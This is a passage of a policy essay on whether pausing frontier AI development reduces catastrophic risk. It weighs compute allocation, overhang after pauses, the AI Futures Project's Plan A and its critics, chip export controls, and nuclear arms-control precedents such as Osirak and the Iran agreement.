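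Both promises become harder to keep together if early knowledge fades. If half of it stops working by the end, Gan's plan would fail in his own scenario, because it needs research to be 7 percent more productive than he assumes. A ceiling can also force the pause to come later than is best for the total risk. If half of early knowledge fades, productivity triples, and the government accepts a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a year's pause has to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. Too little of what researchers learn still works on the final models if the pause begins earlier, and the company has already broken the ceiling if it begins later. The best permitted date is month 13.5, which leaves a total risk of about 32 percent, compared with 27 percent for a pause at month 9.2.

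### Taking computing power from customers instead

A company can do more safety research without any delay by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that this could reduce the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it started at 25 percent. Customers would give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth, while capability research continued at full speed. Letting the company also slow capability research would lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

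The company should take a larger share from customers early and a smaller one later. Knowledge gained early protects more of what follows, and customers lose less then because the first models are worth less to them.

Slowing capability research becomes the better source of computing power when, for example, a company's capability research needs specialised data centres that can't easily serve customers afterwards. Finishing that research early would do little for customers, so they would lose little from a delay. They would lose much more from each month of delay if they could use the computing power as soon as the research finished.

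As customers give up more computing power, each remaining unit is worth more to them, so beyond some point it is better to take the rest from research. Taking it from research is also better if research uses more than about 64 percent of the company's computing power, because a small percentage cut then frees a lot of power and causes little delay. According to Gan, one leading AI company's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power was for purposes other than serving paying customers. At a company like that, slowing capability research would harm customers less than taking the same computing power from them directly.

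## Delays that leak or rebound

A one-year pause rarely postpones a launch by a full year. Other people may continue the work in the meantime, and the people who stopped may move faster once they start again. The length of the pause is the gross delay. The net delay is how much later the dangerous system arrives, and it can be much shorter.

Suppose a company is two years from launching a dangerous system and stops all development for a year. Chip factories keep running, so the company resumes with better machines and works 1.5 times as fast. The remaining two years of work then take 16 months. The launch comes after 28 months instead of 24, so the gross delay is twelve months but the net delay is only four. At twice the old speed, the net delay would be zero. If the company had only six months of work left when it paused, working 1.5 times as fast would recover just two of the twelve months.

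Overhang is unused computing power or methods that accumulate during a pause and allow faster progress afterwards. Safety researchers therefore gain only the net delay before the launch, which is the length of the pause minus the time developers make up afterwards. The months lost to overhang fall late in that period, when researchers could have studied the most capable models.

### When catching up lowers the risk

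In the 18-month scenario that Gan uses to compare pauses, capacity for capability research doubles every year because computing power keeps growing. A company that pauses for the first twelve months therefore resumes with twice the capacity. It then does the work that would have taken 18 months without the pause in about 11, so it finishes only 5.2 months late.

Gan finds that such a pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything from it. The company spends an extra year with its first model, which is not very dangerous, so waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. It then spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels, which subtracts 0.201. Total risk falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent. The table applies Gan's formula to twelve-month pauses that start later.

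| Month when the pause starts | Net delay | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 months | 0.03 | 0.20 | −4.7 points |
| 6 | 7.0 months | 0.06 | 0.24 | −4.9 points |
| 12 | 9.3 months | 0.21 | 0.27 | −1.4 points |
| 15 | 10.6 months | 0.62 | 0.25 | +7.7 points |

A year-long pause that starts at month 15 still produces a net delay of most of a year, but it does harm because the company has a dangerous model in use throughout the pause. Pauses become harmful when they start after month 12.8.

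The result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed, so that each advance to a stronger model carries the same risk whether it takes a week or a month. People who worry about overhang usually think hurried steps are more dangerous. If doubling the speed doubled the risk of each step, the pause at month 0 would raise the total risk from 75 to about 78 percent.

Nobody has measured how the risk of a step depends on its speed. But testers with a week to examine a new model will probably miss faults they would have found in a month, so Gan's assumption looks optimistic. A government could stop companies from speeding up after a pause, which would turn the whole gross delay into net delay. That would remove the extra danger of hurried steps, but also the saving that makes an idle pause worthwhile in Gan's model.

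### Overhang in other technologies

If overhang were common, the history of technology should contain many pauses followed by surges. In December 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, which describes a search for such cases in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A case needed a steady trend, an interruption with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then a rapid return to the trend because an important input had improved in the meantime.

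Only the land speed record came close. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War had diverted industry to other work, and there was little further progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Few people spend much money on breaking this record. If more had, somebody might have tried a jet engine sooner.

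Progress in fibre-optic cables paused and then surged, which looks much more like the expected pattern, but the cause was technical. One new generation of cable needed three changes to work at the same time, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Commenters on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* also discussed the growth of the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, though one objected that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

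AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, rules on recombinant DNA followed the 1974 pause. Investors and skilled workers leave a field they expect to remain restricted. A technology's inputs may also improve more slowly when one of their main customers stops buying, and AI developers are among the main customers for advanced chips.

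These reasons apply best to a long, general ban and hardly at all to a company's six-week pause, because the company's investors stay and its suppliers keep building. One reader of AI Impacts also pointed out that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper during a pause. The historical search is a good reason not to assume a full rebound after every pause, but it is weaker evidence about a plan to keep building computers while holding AI back.

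### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends steps to delay superintelligence until 2040. It assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, stop AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restart it in 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, sets out the plan's four principles in an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments should buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself. Companies should publish their AI research. Access to AI should spread widely, so that other companies and countries can catch up. Finally, the changes should be reversible, so that the world returns to roughly where it was if the deal collapses.

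The plan holds back software while computing power grows. This lets developers improve AI by running larger models whose reasoning people can read, instead of more efficient models with unreadable reasoning. But anyone who broke the deal could also use the new machines. Kokotajlo says a renewed race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. On the plan's own figures, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes AI's self-improvement about five times as fast. After a breakdown in 2033, the surge would therefore be

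5 × 5 = 25

times faster than if it had happened without the plan. After a breakdown in 2040 it would be 5⁴, or about 600, times faster. Progress that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The figure for 2040 is only a rough guide. The two ends of the plan's range for growth in computing power after 2034 imply surges about 240 and 1,600 times faster. The figure depends even more on the returns to computing power. Gan assumes that a tenfold increase makes research only about three times as fast, which would make the surge 10 times faster in 2033 and 100 times faster in 2040. A year of progress would then take less than four days in 2040, so Forethought's objection still holds under a much more cautious assumption.

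Forbidden algorithms would pile up as well as machines. Companies could still invent new algorithms, but they would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Someone who broke the deal could start using all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to attempt a surge, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

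How much a rebound matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent if the plan holds and 50 percent if it breaks down. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent without the plan should support it only if the chance of a breakdown is below about 17 percent. Someone who thinks it is 40 percent should accept up to a 79 percent chance of a breakdown. Kokotajlo thinks catastrophe is likely if things continue as they are, and puts the risk at about 15 percent even under Plan A. So he can reasonably worry less about a rebound than people who start with a low estimate.

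### Destroying the new computers

Plan A deals with the rebound by making each side able to destroy the other's computers. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada under the same arrangement. Chip factories and robots would also be in zones where the other side could easily destroy them, because a side that kept them could quickly rebuild its computers.

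Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors would have to notice a violation quickly, since a surge might be over in days. The cheating country could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspections. The other side would then have to destroy the data centres before the cheating country could defend them or copy its best models elsewhere. With three or more advanced countries, it becomes hard to place the machines so that every country can stop every other.

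Forethought's greatest concern is that leaders would not go through with destroying a cheating rival's data centres. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, and it would also discourage China from destroying American data centres, since China would expect to lose its own. Both countries would also lose factories and robots that by then made up most of their economies. And the country that cheated might already have saved its new models, in which case destroying the machines would not restore an equal race.

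China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under the plan, it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. But each country would also keep some in storage, in the proportions that existed before the deal, so if both sides destroyed everything else, China would be left with about a tenth as much as the United States.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck two economies and perhaps start a war. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would observe and destroy computing power but includes no decision procedures. This gap matters most when a violation is ambiguous and somebody has to decide within hours whether the evidence is good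 enough.

### Limiting hardware first

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach at the start, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. This would leave much less unused computing power if the deal collapsed. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that heavy restrictions on chip supply could on their own add 15 to 30 years of delay in many cases.

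Developers would have to rely more on efficient models, which might reason in ways that people can't read. New software could also leak to secret projects far more easily than a data centre could. Forethought suggests reducing leaks with better security, methods that work only at very large scale, and software that runs well only on approved machines.

The strongest argument for starting with a hardware limit is option value, because switching from a limit to Plan A is much easier than the reverse. If governments limit hardware and later find efficient models too dangerous, they can build more data centres, although this takes time. If they let hardware grow and later find that they can't enforce the deal, they would have to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world. Forethought remains unsure which approach is safer overall.

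A limit on computing power also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Another commenter warned that researchers who publish freely will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest machines, and wanted governments to restrict the spread of new algorithms too. Someone estimated in reply that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, limiting hardware also slows most algorithmic progress, but the remaining tenth could eventually make the limit ineffective. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules but warned that limiting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

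### Secret work and unintended effects

Most AI chips are hard to hide because they sit in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that inspectors could trace many of the others through chip makers' sales records. It gives the plan's estimate that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

If the remaining 1.5 percent stayed hidden and the open projects grew a hundredfold, the secret share would shrink to about 0.015 percent of the total. Kokotajlo argues that a project with smuggled chips could therefore not keep up. But it could still be dangerous after falling behind, because if all research is public and the best methods keep improving, a fixed number of hidden chips becomes more capable every year.

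*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, including by driving work into secrecy. Bostrom also fears that a government would exempt national security, which would move AI development from civilian companies to the armed forces. The work would then be less open to scrutiny and more focused on weapons, and the people doing it might be less competent at alignment. A tightly enforced international ban might avoid this, but the authority enforcing it could become oppressive.

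Other items on the list do harm even if no pause happens. If campaigners warn of a disaster that does not come, nobody may believe their next warning. Their campaign could convince governments that AI is a strategic prize and intensify the race, or provoke companies into playing down the danger and sidelining their safety researchers. It might also produce rules that create paperwork without reducing the risk. Like a false alarm, a pause that comes too early can damage campaigners' credibility.

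Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and he accepts that calls for a pause can also help, for example by attracting money to safety research as a less drastic alternative. The list is most useful for comparing kinds of pause. A company that uses part of its lead to take precautions needs no new authority, creates no military exemption, and has to end its pause once a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more of the listed dangers, especially if it comes from a general political movement against AI.

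A temporary ban could also become permanent. AI Impacts notes that when a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it usually still exists, while the industry that opposes it has become poorer. If a pause has a one-in-twenty chance of never ending, it must raise the chance of a good launch from 50 percent to about 53 percent to make up for that risk. This is a modest requirement for a pause that supports useful research, but a pause without such research would not meet it.

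An automatic end date makes a pause less likely to become permanent but more likely to cause a rebound, because everyone can prepare to restart at full speed on the same day. Someone who fears both outcomes might prefer a pause that ends in stages, with limits on speed for some time afterwards. Plan A deliberately sets no firm end date and allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

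### Chip export controls

American export controls are the closest governments have come to a real limit on AI compute. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. The controls aim to hold back one competitor, and American companies can still use as many chips as they can buy.

The limit has leaked in several ways. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slightly weaker versions that it could still sell to China, until the American government tightened the rules. Smugglers brought in other chips through third countries. Chinese companies also used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, without importing them. To close this gap, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues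 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if full enforcement cuts off its access to chips abroad. That would add roughly six months to each new generation of models. This is one company's forecast, and it is better evidence that the earlier controls leaked than of how long they delayed anyone.

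The AI Futures Project's estimate that America leads by four to eight months doesn't establish how much the controls slowed China either. Some gap would probably exist without them, and nobody can observe how fast Chinese laboratories would have moved with all the chips they wanted. Restrictions also give China a reason to spend more on its own chips and research, which could shorten the delay over time.

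A model can at least show why a rival's computing power matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind a leader that has stopped. The country needs 12 months to catch up if it has much less computing power than the leader, but only 4.4 months if it has the same amount. On these assumptions, controls that preserve the difference in computing power give the leader nearly eight more months to pause safely, even if they don't change its six-month lead.

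But such controls may not last. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. Only part of Nvidia's sales was at stake, so a compute limit that threatened a whole economy would face far stronger opposition.

### Does a pause only hand over the lead?

The usual objection to one company or country pausing is that a less careful rival will overtake it. The dangerous system would then arrive almost as early, and the careful developer would have lost its influence over the launch.

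This would be right if a rival's speed did not depend on the leader, but followers learn from leaders by reading their research, copying their products and hiring their staff. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and also closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by imitation. At first, imitation supplies 81 percent of its progress. The follower slows down as it gets closer because there is less to copy, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

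Kokotajlo likewise says that slowing the United States would also slow China. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. If much of China's progress comes from imitation, Amodei's six-week delay would probably shorten America's lead by less than six weeks.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgement and chose the strength of imitation to match it, so the model explains that judgement without confirming it. Imitation may also matter less between the leading American companies. They are only a few months apart and can do most of the research themselves, so a company that pauses alone for half a year could easily fall behind.

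A national rule can also reduce the risk from the country it slows while increasing the risk to the world. Gan examines a case where a follower keeps racing and its safety research is half as productive as the leader's. A monthly limit on risk, or a rule that companies use only older models for AI research, lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe. But both raise the chance that someone does, because they slow the leader late, when a follower that catches up also has very capable models. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety spreads the delay more evenly over time.

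The objection to unilateral action is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against one that uses only part of a clear lead. A mutual pause addresses the objection more fully, but only while each country has time to respond if the other cheats. Suppose both countries pause while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. After two years, a follower that secretly resumed could catch the still-paused leader in 5.7 months instead of 12. In Gan's example, the two governments would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter this for only the first 18.9 months. The limit would be 25.5 months if both did safety research that the other could verify, and 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start.

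Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040 is far longer than any of these limits, but its computing power also grows much more slowly by then. At the middle of the plan's range, the growth that takes 18.9 months in Gan would take about 4.7 years, almost the whole pause. Plan A loses some of that advantage by letting China catch up beforehand, because a rival that starts out even needs less time to get dangerously far ahead.

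## Arms control: how long delays last

Since the 1940s, governments have tried to delay other countries from getting nuclear weapons, by agreement or by bombing, and many of those delays began long enough ago that we can now judge them. Delay doesn't make nuclear weapons safer, so it is useful mainly if governments reach a lasting settlement in the meantime or the country that wants the bomb changes its mind.

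### The test moratorium of 1958–61

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they held talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for one year and renew the halt each year if the talks made progress. The three countries signed no treaty and admitted no inspectors. The halt lasted 34 months, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Two months later it set off the largest bomb in history, with a yield of about 50 megatons.

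| Year | US tests | Soviet tests | British tests | French tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The three countries carried out 246 tests between September 1961 and the end of 1962. That averages 59 a year over the 50 months since the moratorium began, slightly more than their total of 55 in 1957. By this measure, the moratorium delayed tests but prevented none. Comparing the average with the higher total for 1958 suggests that it prevented some, but that year's total included a rush to finish tests before the moratorium.

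A test series as large as the Soviet one takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing during the talks. Weapons designers on both sides also had a stock of untested ideas, much as AI developers might have unused computing power after a pause. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. France, which was not part of the moratorium, tested its first bomb while it was in effect.

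The delay was still somewhat useful. Scientists worked on telling underground explosions from earthquakes, and found it harder than they had expected in 1958. The two sides never agreed on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they left underground tests out and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. None of the three countries has tested in the atmosphere since. The moratorium did not cause that result by itself, but the treaty covered the kinds of test that years of technical work had shown governments could check.

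### Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built research reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Israel wanted to stop Iraq from using it to make plutonium for a bomb. Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later claimed the strike had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years.

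The length of the delay depends on when Iraq would have had a bomb if Israel had left the reactor alone. Experts disagreed widely about how much plutonium Iraq could have made. The next table shows how long Iraq would have needed to make 5 kilograms, the least that even a very sophisticated bomb requires, calculated from the estimates that Reiter collected.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
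|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq's own scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service thought producing enough plutonium for even one warhead would probably take 10 to 30 years. All these figures assume that nobody caught the Iraqis, but Reiter thinks somebody would have. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians permanently on site. It would also have used more fuel than normal research, and France supplied the fuel.

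A former inspector, Roger Richter, argued after the attack that Iraq could have kept inspectors away on a pretext. It had done so for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. But some French technicians stayed throughout, and inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter's case seems stronger, though it depends on France's willingness to cut off a paying customer.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to show that the strike set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, one of the Iraqi scientists, said in 2003 that the staff had grown from 400 people to 7,000, though he changed his account of other matters over the years, so that figure deserves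 some caution.

Iraq may have had a nuclear weapons programme before 1981. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a nuclear weapon. This is compatible with the view that Iraq had no programme before 1981 if Saddam wanted a bomb but had not yet given anyone the money and organisation to make one. In that case, the strike brought forward an effort that Iraq might have made later anyway, since it was at war with Iran.

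American officials saw this possibility almost at once. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes a State Department assessment from August 1981, which called the damage a temporary setback and warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons. Foreign governments still made poor use of the decade. Inspectors kept visiting the sites Iraq had declared, and were shocked after the 1991 Gulf War to learn how much it had built elsewhere.

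That war ended the programme, because the ceasefire terms let inspectors find and dismantle it. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, argues that the strike therefore gave "just enough of a delay" to stop Iraq from ever getting a bomb. His argument holds only if the reactor would have given Iraq a bomb before 1991. On the Israeli or French figures it could have, if the Iraqis had also evaded the inspectors and solved the engineering problems. On the congressional estimate, the reactor would not have supplied enough plutonium in time, and the strike mostly gave Iraq a reason to try harder to build a bomb.

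### Other attacks on nuclear sites

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a country attacked the nuclear facilities or materials of a state without nuclear weapons. Osirak is the best-known case. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann compared such attacks in wartime and peacetime and found that they can delay the target's nuclear progress, but usually only modestly. They also found that the conditions that made some attacks more successful would be hard to repeat against Iran.

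The sample is too small to give a reliable average, and most of the attacks came during wars that were also destroying the target's economy. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, recognises only three attacks aimed specifically at a nuclear programme: on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, on Osirak, and on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

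The brief suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country with one imported reactor may decide that replacing it would cost too much, or find that nobody will sell it another. Syria, which had North Korean help, is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, and civil war broke out there four years after the attack. A country that can make its own nuclear fuel will recover faster, and has more officials and scientists whose careers depend on continuing the program. Braut-Hegghammer named Iran as a country where an attack might speed up work on a bomb.

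### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. The negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that the limits increased this from two or three months to about a year.

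The estimate depends on how much enrichment a bomb requires and how fast Iran's centrifuges could do it. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and making one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 of them. The agreement let Iran run 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, each of which supplies about 0.9 units a year, so the work would take about 14 months. Starting with the low-enriched uranium that the agreement let Iran keep would save two or three of those months.

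The longer breakout time gave other countries a year's warning, during which they could respond with sanctions, diplomacy or force. This is different from a delay to the bomb itself. If Iran never decided to build one, the agreement postponed nothing. Even with enough material for a bomb, Iran would still have had to turn it into a working weapon, which could take many more months.

The limit on centrifuges would expire after 10 years, and the limits on the stockpile and the level of enrichment after 15. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge manufacturing for 20 years and the uranium ore supply for 25. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero in years 13 to 15, as Iran brought in better centrifuges. Critics said Iran only had to wait for the limits to expire. Supporters answered that ten or more years might bring a different government in Tehran or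 a follow-up agreement, and that a later US president would know more and could still choose any of the options available in 2015, including force.

President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, 28 months after it took effect, and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for another year, then began breaking them in July 2019. It started enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. Negotiators had meant to keep that time at a year for most of a decade, but it stayed there for about three and a half years.

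Iran had also gained knowledge during the breakdown that no new agreement could undo, such as how to run faster centrifuges. Its stockpile of enriched uranium mattered even more. Taking uranium from 60 percent to weapons grade requires only about 1 percent of the work of starting from natural uranium. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the 2015 agreement allowed could do this in less than a week. Returning to the old cap on centrifuges would have restored very little warning time unless Iran also gave up the uranium it had already enriched.

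### The strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists. The United States joined nine days later, using its largest conventional bomb on the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. Prime Minister Netanyahu said that Israel aimed to "eliminate" the programme, which would be more than a delay. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects the estimates of the delay that officials gave over the next few weeks.

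| Who estimated | Effect of the strikes |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | A delay of "maybe a few months" |
| Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Iran could enrich again in a "matter of months" |
| Pentagon | A delay of one to two years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of "many years" |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, estimated when Iran could start enriching uranium again, while the Israeli commission estimated when it could build weapons. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that Iran could not make a bomb without the plant that turned uranium gas into metal, which had been destroyed. If he was right, the delay lasts until Iran replaces the missing part that takes longest to rebuild, which may not be an enrichment plant. The estimates also came from people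 with reasons to prefer a long delay or a short one, and nobody had inspected the damage.

American intelligence agencies think the setback might have been only six months if Iran had begun repairs immediately, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, which relays a New York Times report from July 2026. But the agencies saw no move to restart enrichment. By the end of November 2026, more than 17 months had passed since the bombing. If the assessment still holds, the actual delay is about three times as long as the bombs alone would have caused. The extra delay presumably comes from Iran's fear of further attacks and from the attacks that followed.

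On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a new round of strikes on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the same intelligence assessments, his son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, seems to want nuclear weapons more than his father did, and the killing strengthened that wish. Much of the information about the son's views dates from before the war, so the evidence is weak. American officials also said that Iran had moved centrifuges into a fortified underground complex known as Pickaxe Mountain.

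By November the large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but the war had no settlement. In June the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) had reported a draft deal, described by American officials, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. Five months later, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported that the security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said not "a single atom" of enriched material would leave Iran and denied that any talks were under way. It also reported that an American naval blockade of Iran's ports continued. On 21 November Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that negotiations had stalled over the stockpile.

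The strikes also left the outside world knowing much less about the programme. Before them, the IAEA knew of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and could not verify what had happened to the uranium. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms of the uranium are buried at Isfahan, in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank. American agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach it through a narrow opening.

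Isfahan may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material. The 2015 agreement gave other governments warning of any rush to build a bomb. The strikes probably moved Iran further from a bomb, for now, but left those governments less able to detect an attempt to build one.

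### When a delay ends as prevention

A delay can stop a country from ever getting the bomb if its leaders lose interest or lose power before the delay ends. The chance of this is v/(v + b), as in the race between a vaccine and an infection, but here v is the rate at which political change arrives and b is the rate at which the bomb arrives.

Suppose a country would take five years on average to build a bomb, and a political change that would end its programme takes 20 years on average. The chance that the change comes first is 20 percent. A strike or agreement that doubles the time needed for the bomb raises this to 33 percent. But if a strike also makes the country's leaders so determined that the change takes 40 years on average, the chance drops back to 20 percent, and the strike has not made a bomb any less likely. The dispute about Osirak is over whether the delay outweighed the added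 determination, and the dispute about Iran may turn out to be the same.

If other countries can keep renewing the delay, the odds improve. At the same rate as at the start of the example, holding the programme back for 20 years gives a 63 percent chance that the change arrives in that time.

Taiwan shows how this can work. Its government began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1960s, after China's first nuclear test, and bought a research reactor from Canada that could make plutonium. In 1976 and 1977 the United States discovered work on extracting the plutonium and made Taiwan stop. Ten years later Taiwan was secretly building another extraction facility. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States with evidence. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same week, and Washington pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui,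 to close the reactor. Lee agreed and later led Taiwan to democracy, and Taiwan has never built a bomb.

The first intervention delayed Taiwan's nuclear weapons program by about a decade but did not persuade the government to give it up. It succeeded because the United States was still watching when the work resumed, and because Taiwan depended on American weapons and nuclear fuel. Chiang's death also helped by giving Taiwan a new leader at the right time, which nobody could have planned in 1977.

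North Korea, by contrast, eventually built a bomb. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years, while the same family stayed in power and both sides fell behind on their promises. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

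### How AI differs

Uranium is easier to inspect than AI. Inspectors can weigh it, and specks of dust can reveal enrichment years after it took place. Inspectors can also find a large data centre, but from outside they can't easily tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a more dangerous model. A finished model resembles Iran's 60 percent uranium in that most of the work has already been done, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original. If inspectors can lose track of 440 kilograms of uranium, governments should not expect to keep count of copied files.

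AI also moves much faster than diplomacy. Negotiators needed 20 months to get from an interim agreement with Iran to the final one, longer than Gan's entire 18-month scenario. Governments that wait for a crisis before designing inspections would probably still be negotiating when the dangerous systems arrived. The test moratorium is a better guide than the Iran deal, because governments stopped testing first and tried to work out the inspections afterwards, and they still had not agreed on them after nearly three years.

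A country that delays another's nuclear programme usually gives up little of its own. Israel kept its programme when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the United States kept its arsenal when it limited Iran's enrichment. American chip export controls are similarly one-sided. An AI company that pauses its own training loses time itself, as the three nuclear powers did when they suspended nuclear tests in 1958. This makes the pause harder to sustain while rivals continue, but it does not give them the grievance that Iraq had after the bombing.

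Delaying AI also sacrifices more of the technology's benefits than delaying nuclear weapons does. The 2015 agreement let Iran keep running its nuclear power station, whereas a long halt to AI might postpone medical treatments along with the danger. On the other hand, safety researchers can at least hope to make AI safe during a delay, while no amount of waiting would have made an Iraqi bomb safe. A delay to AI could therefore succeed even if every government and company still wanted the technology when the delay ended.
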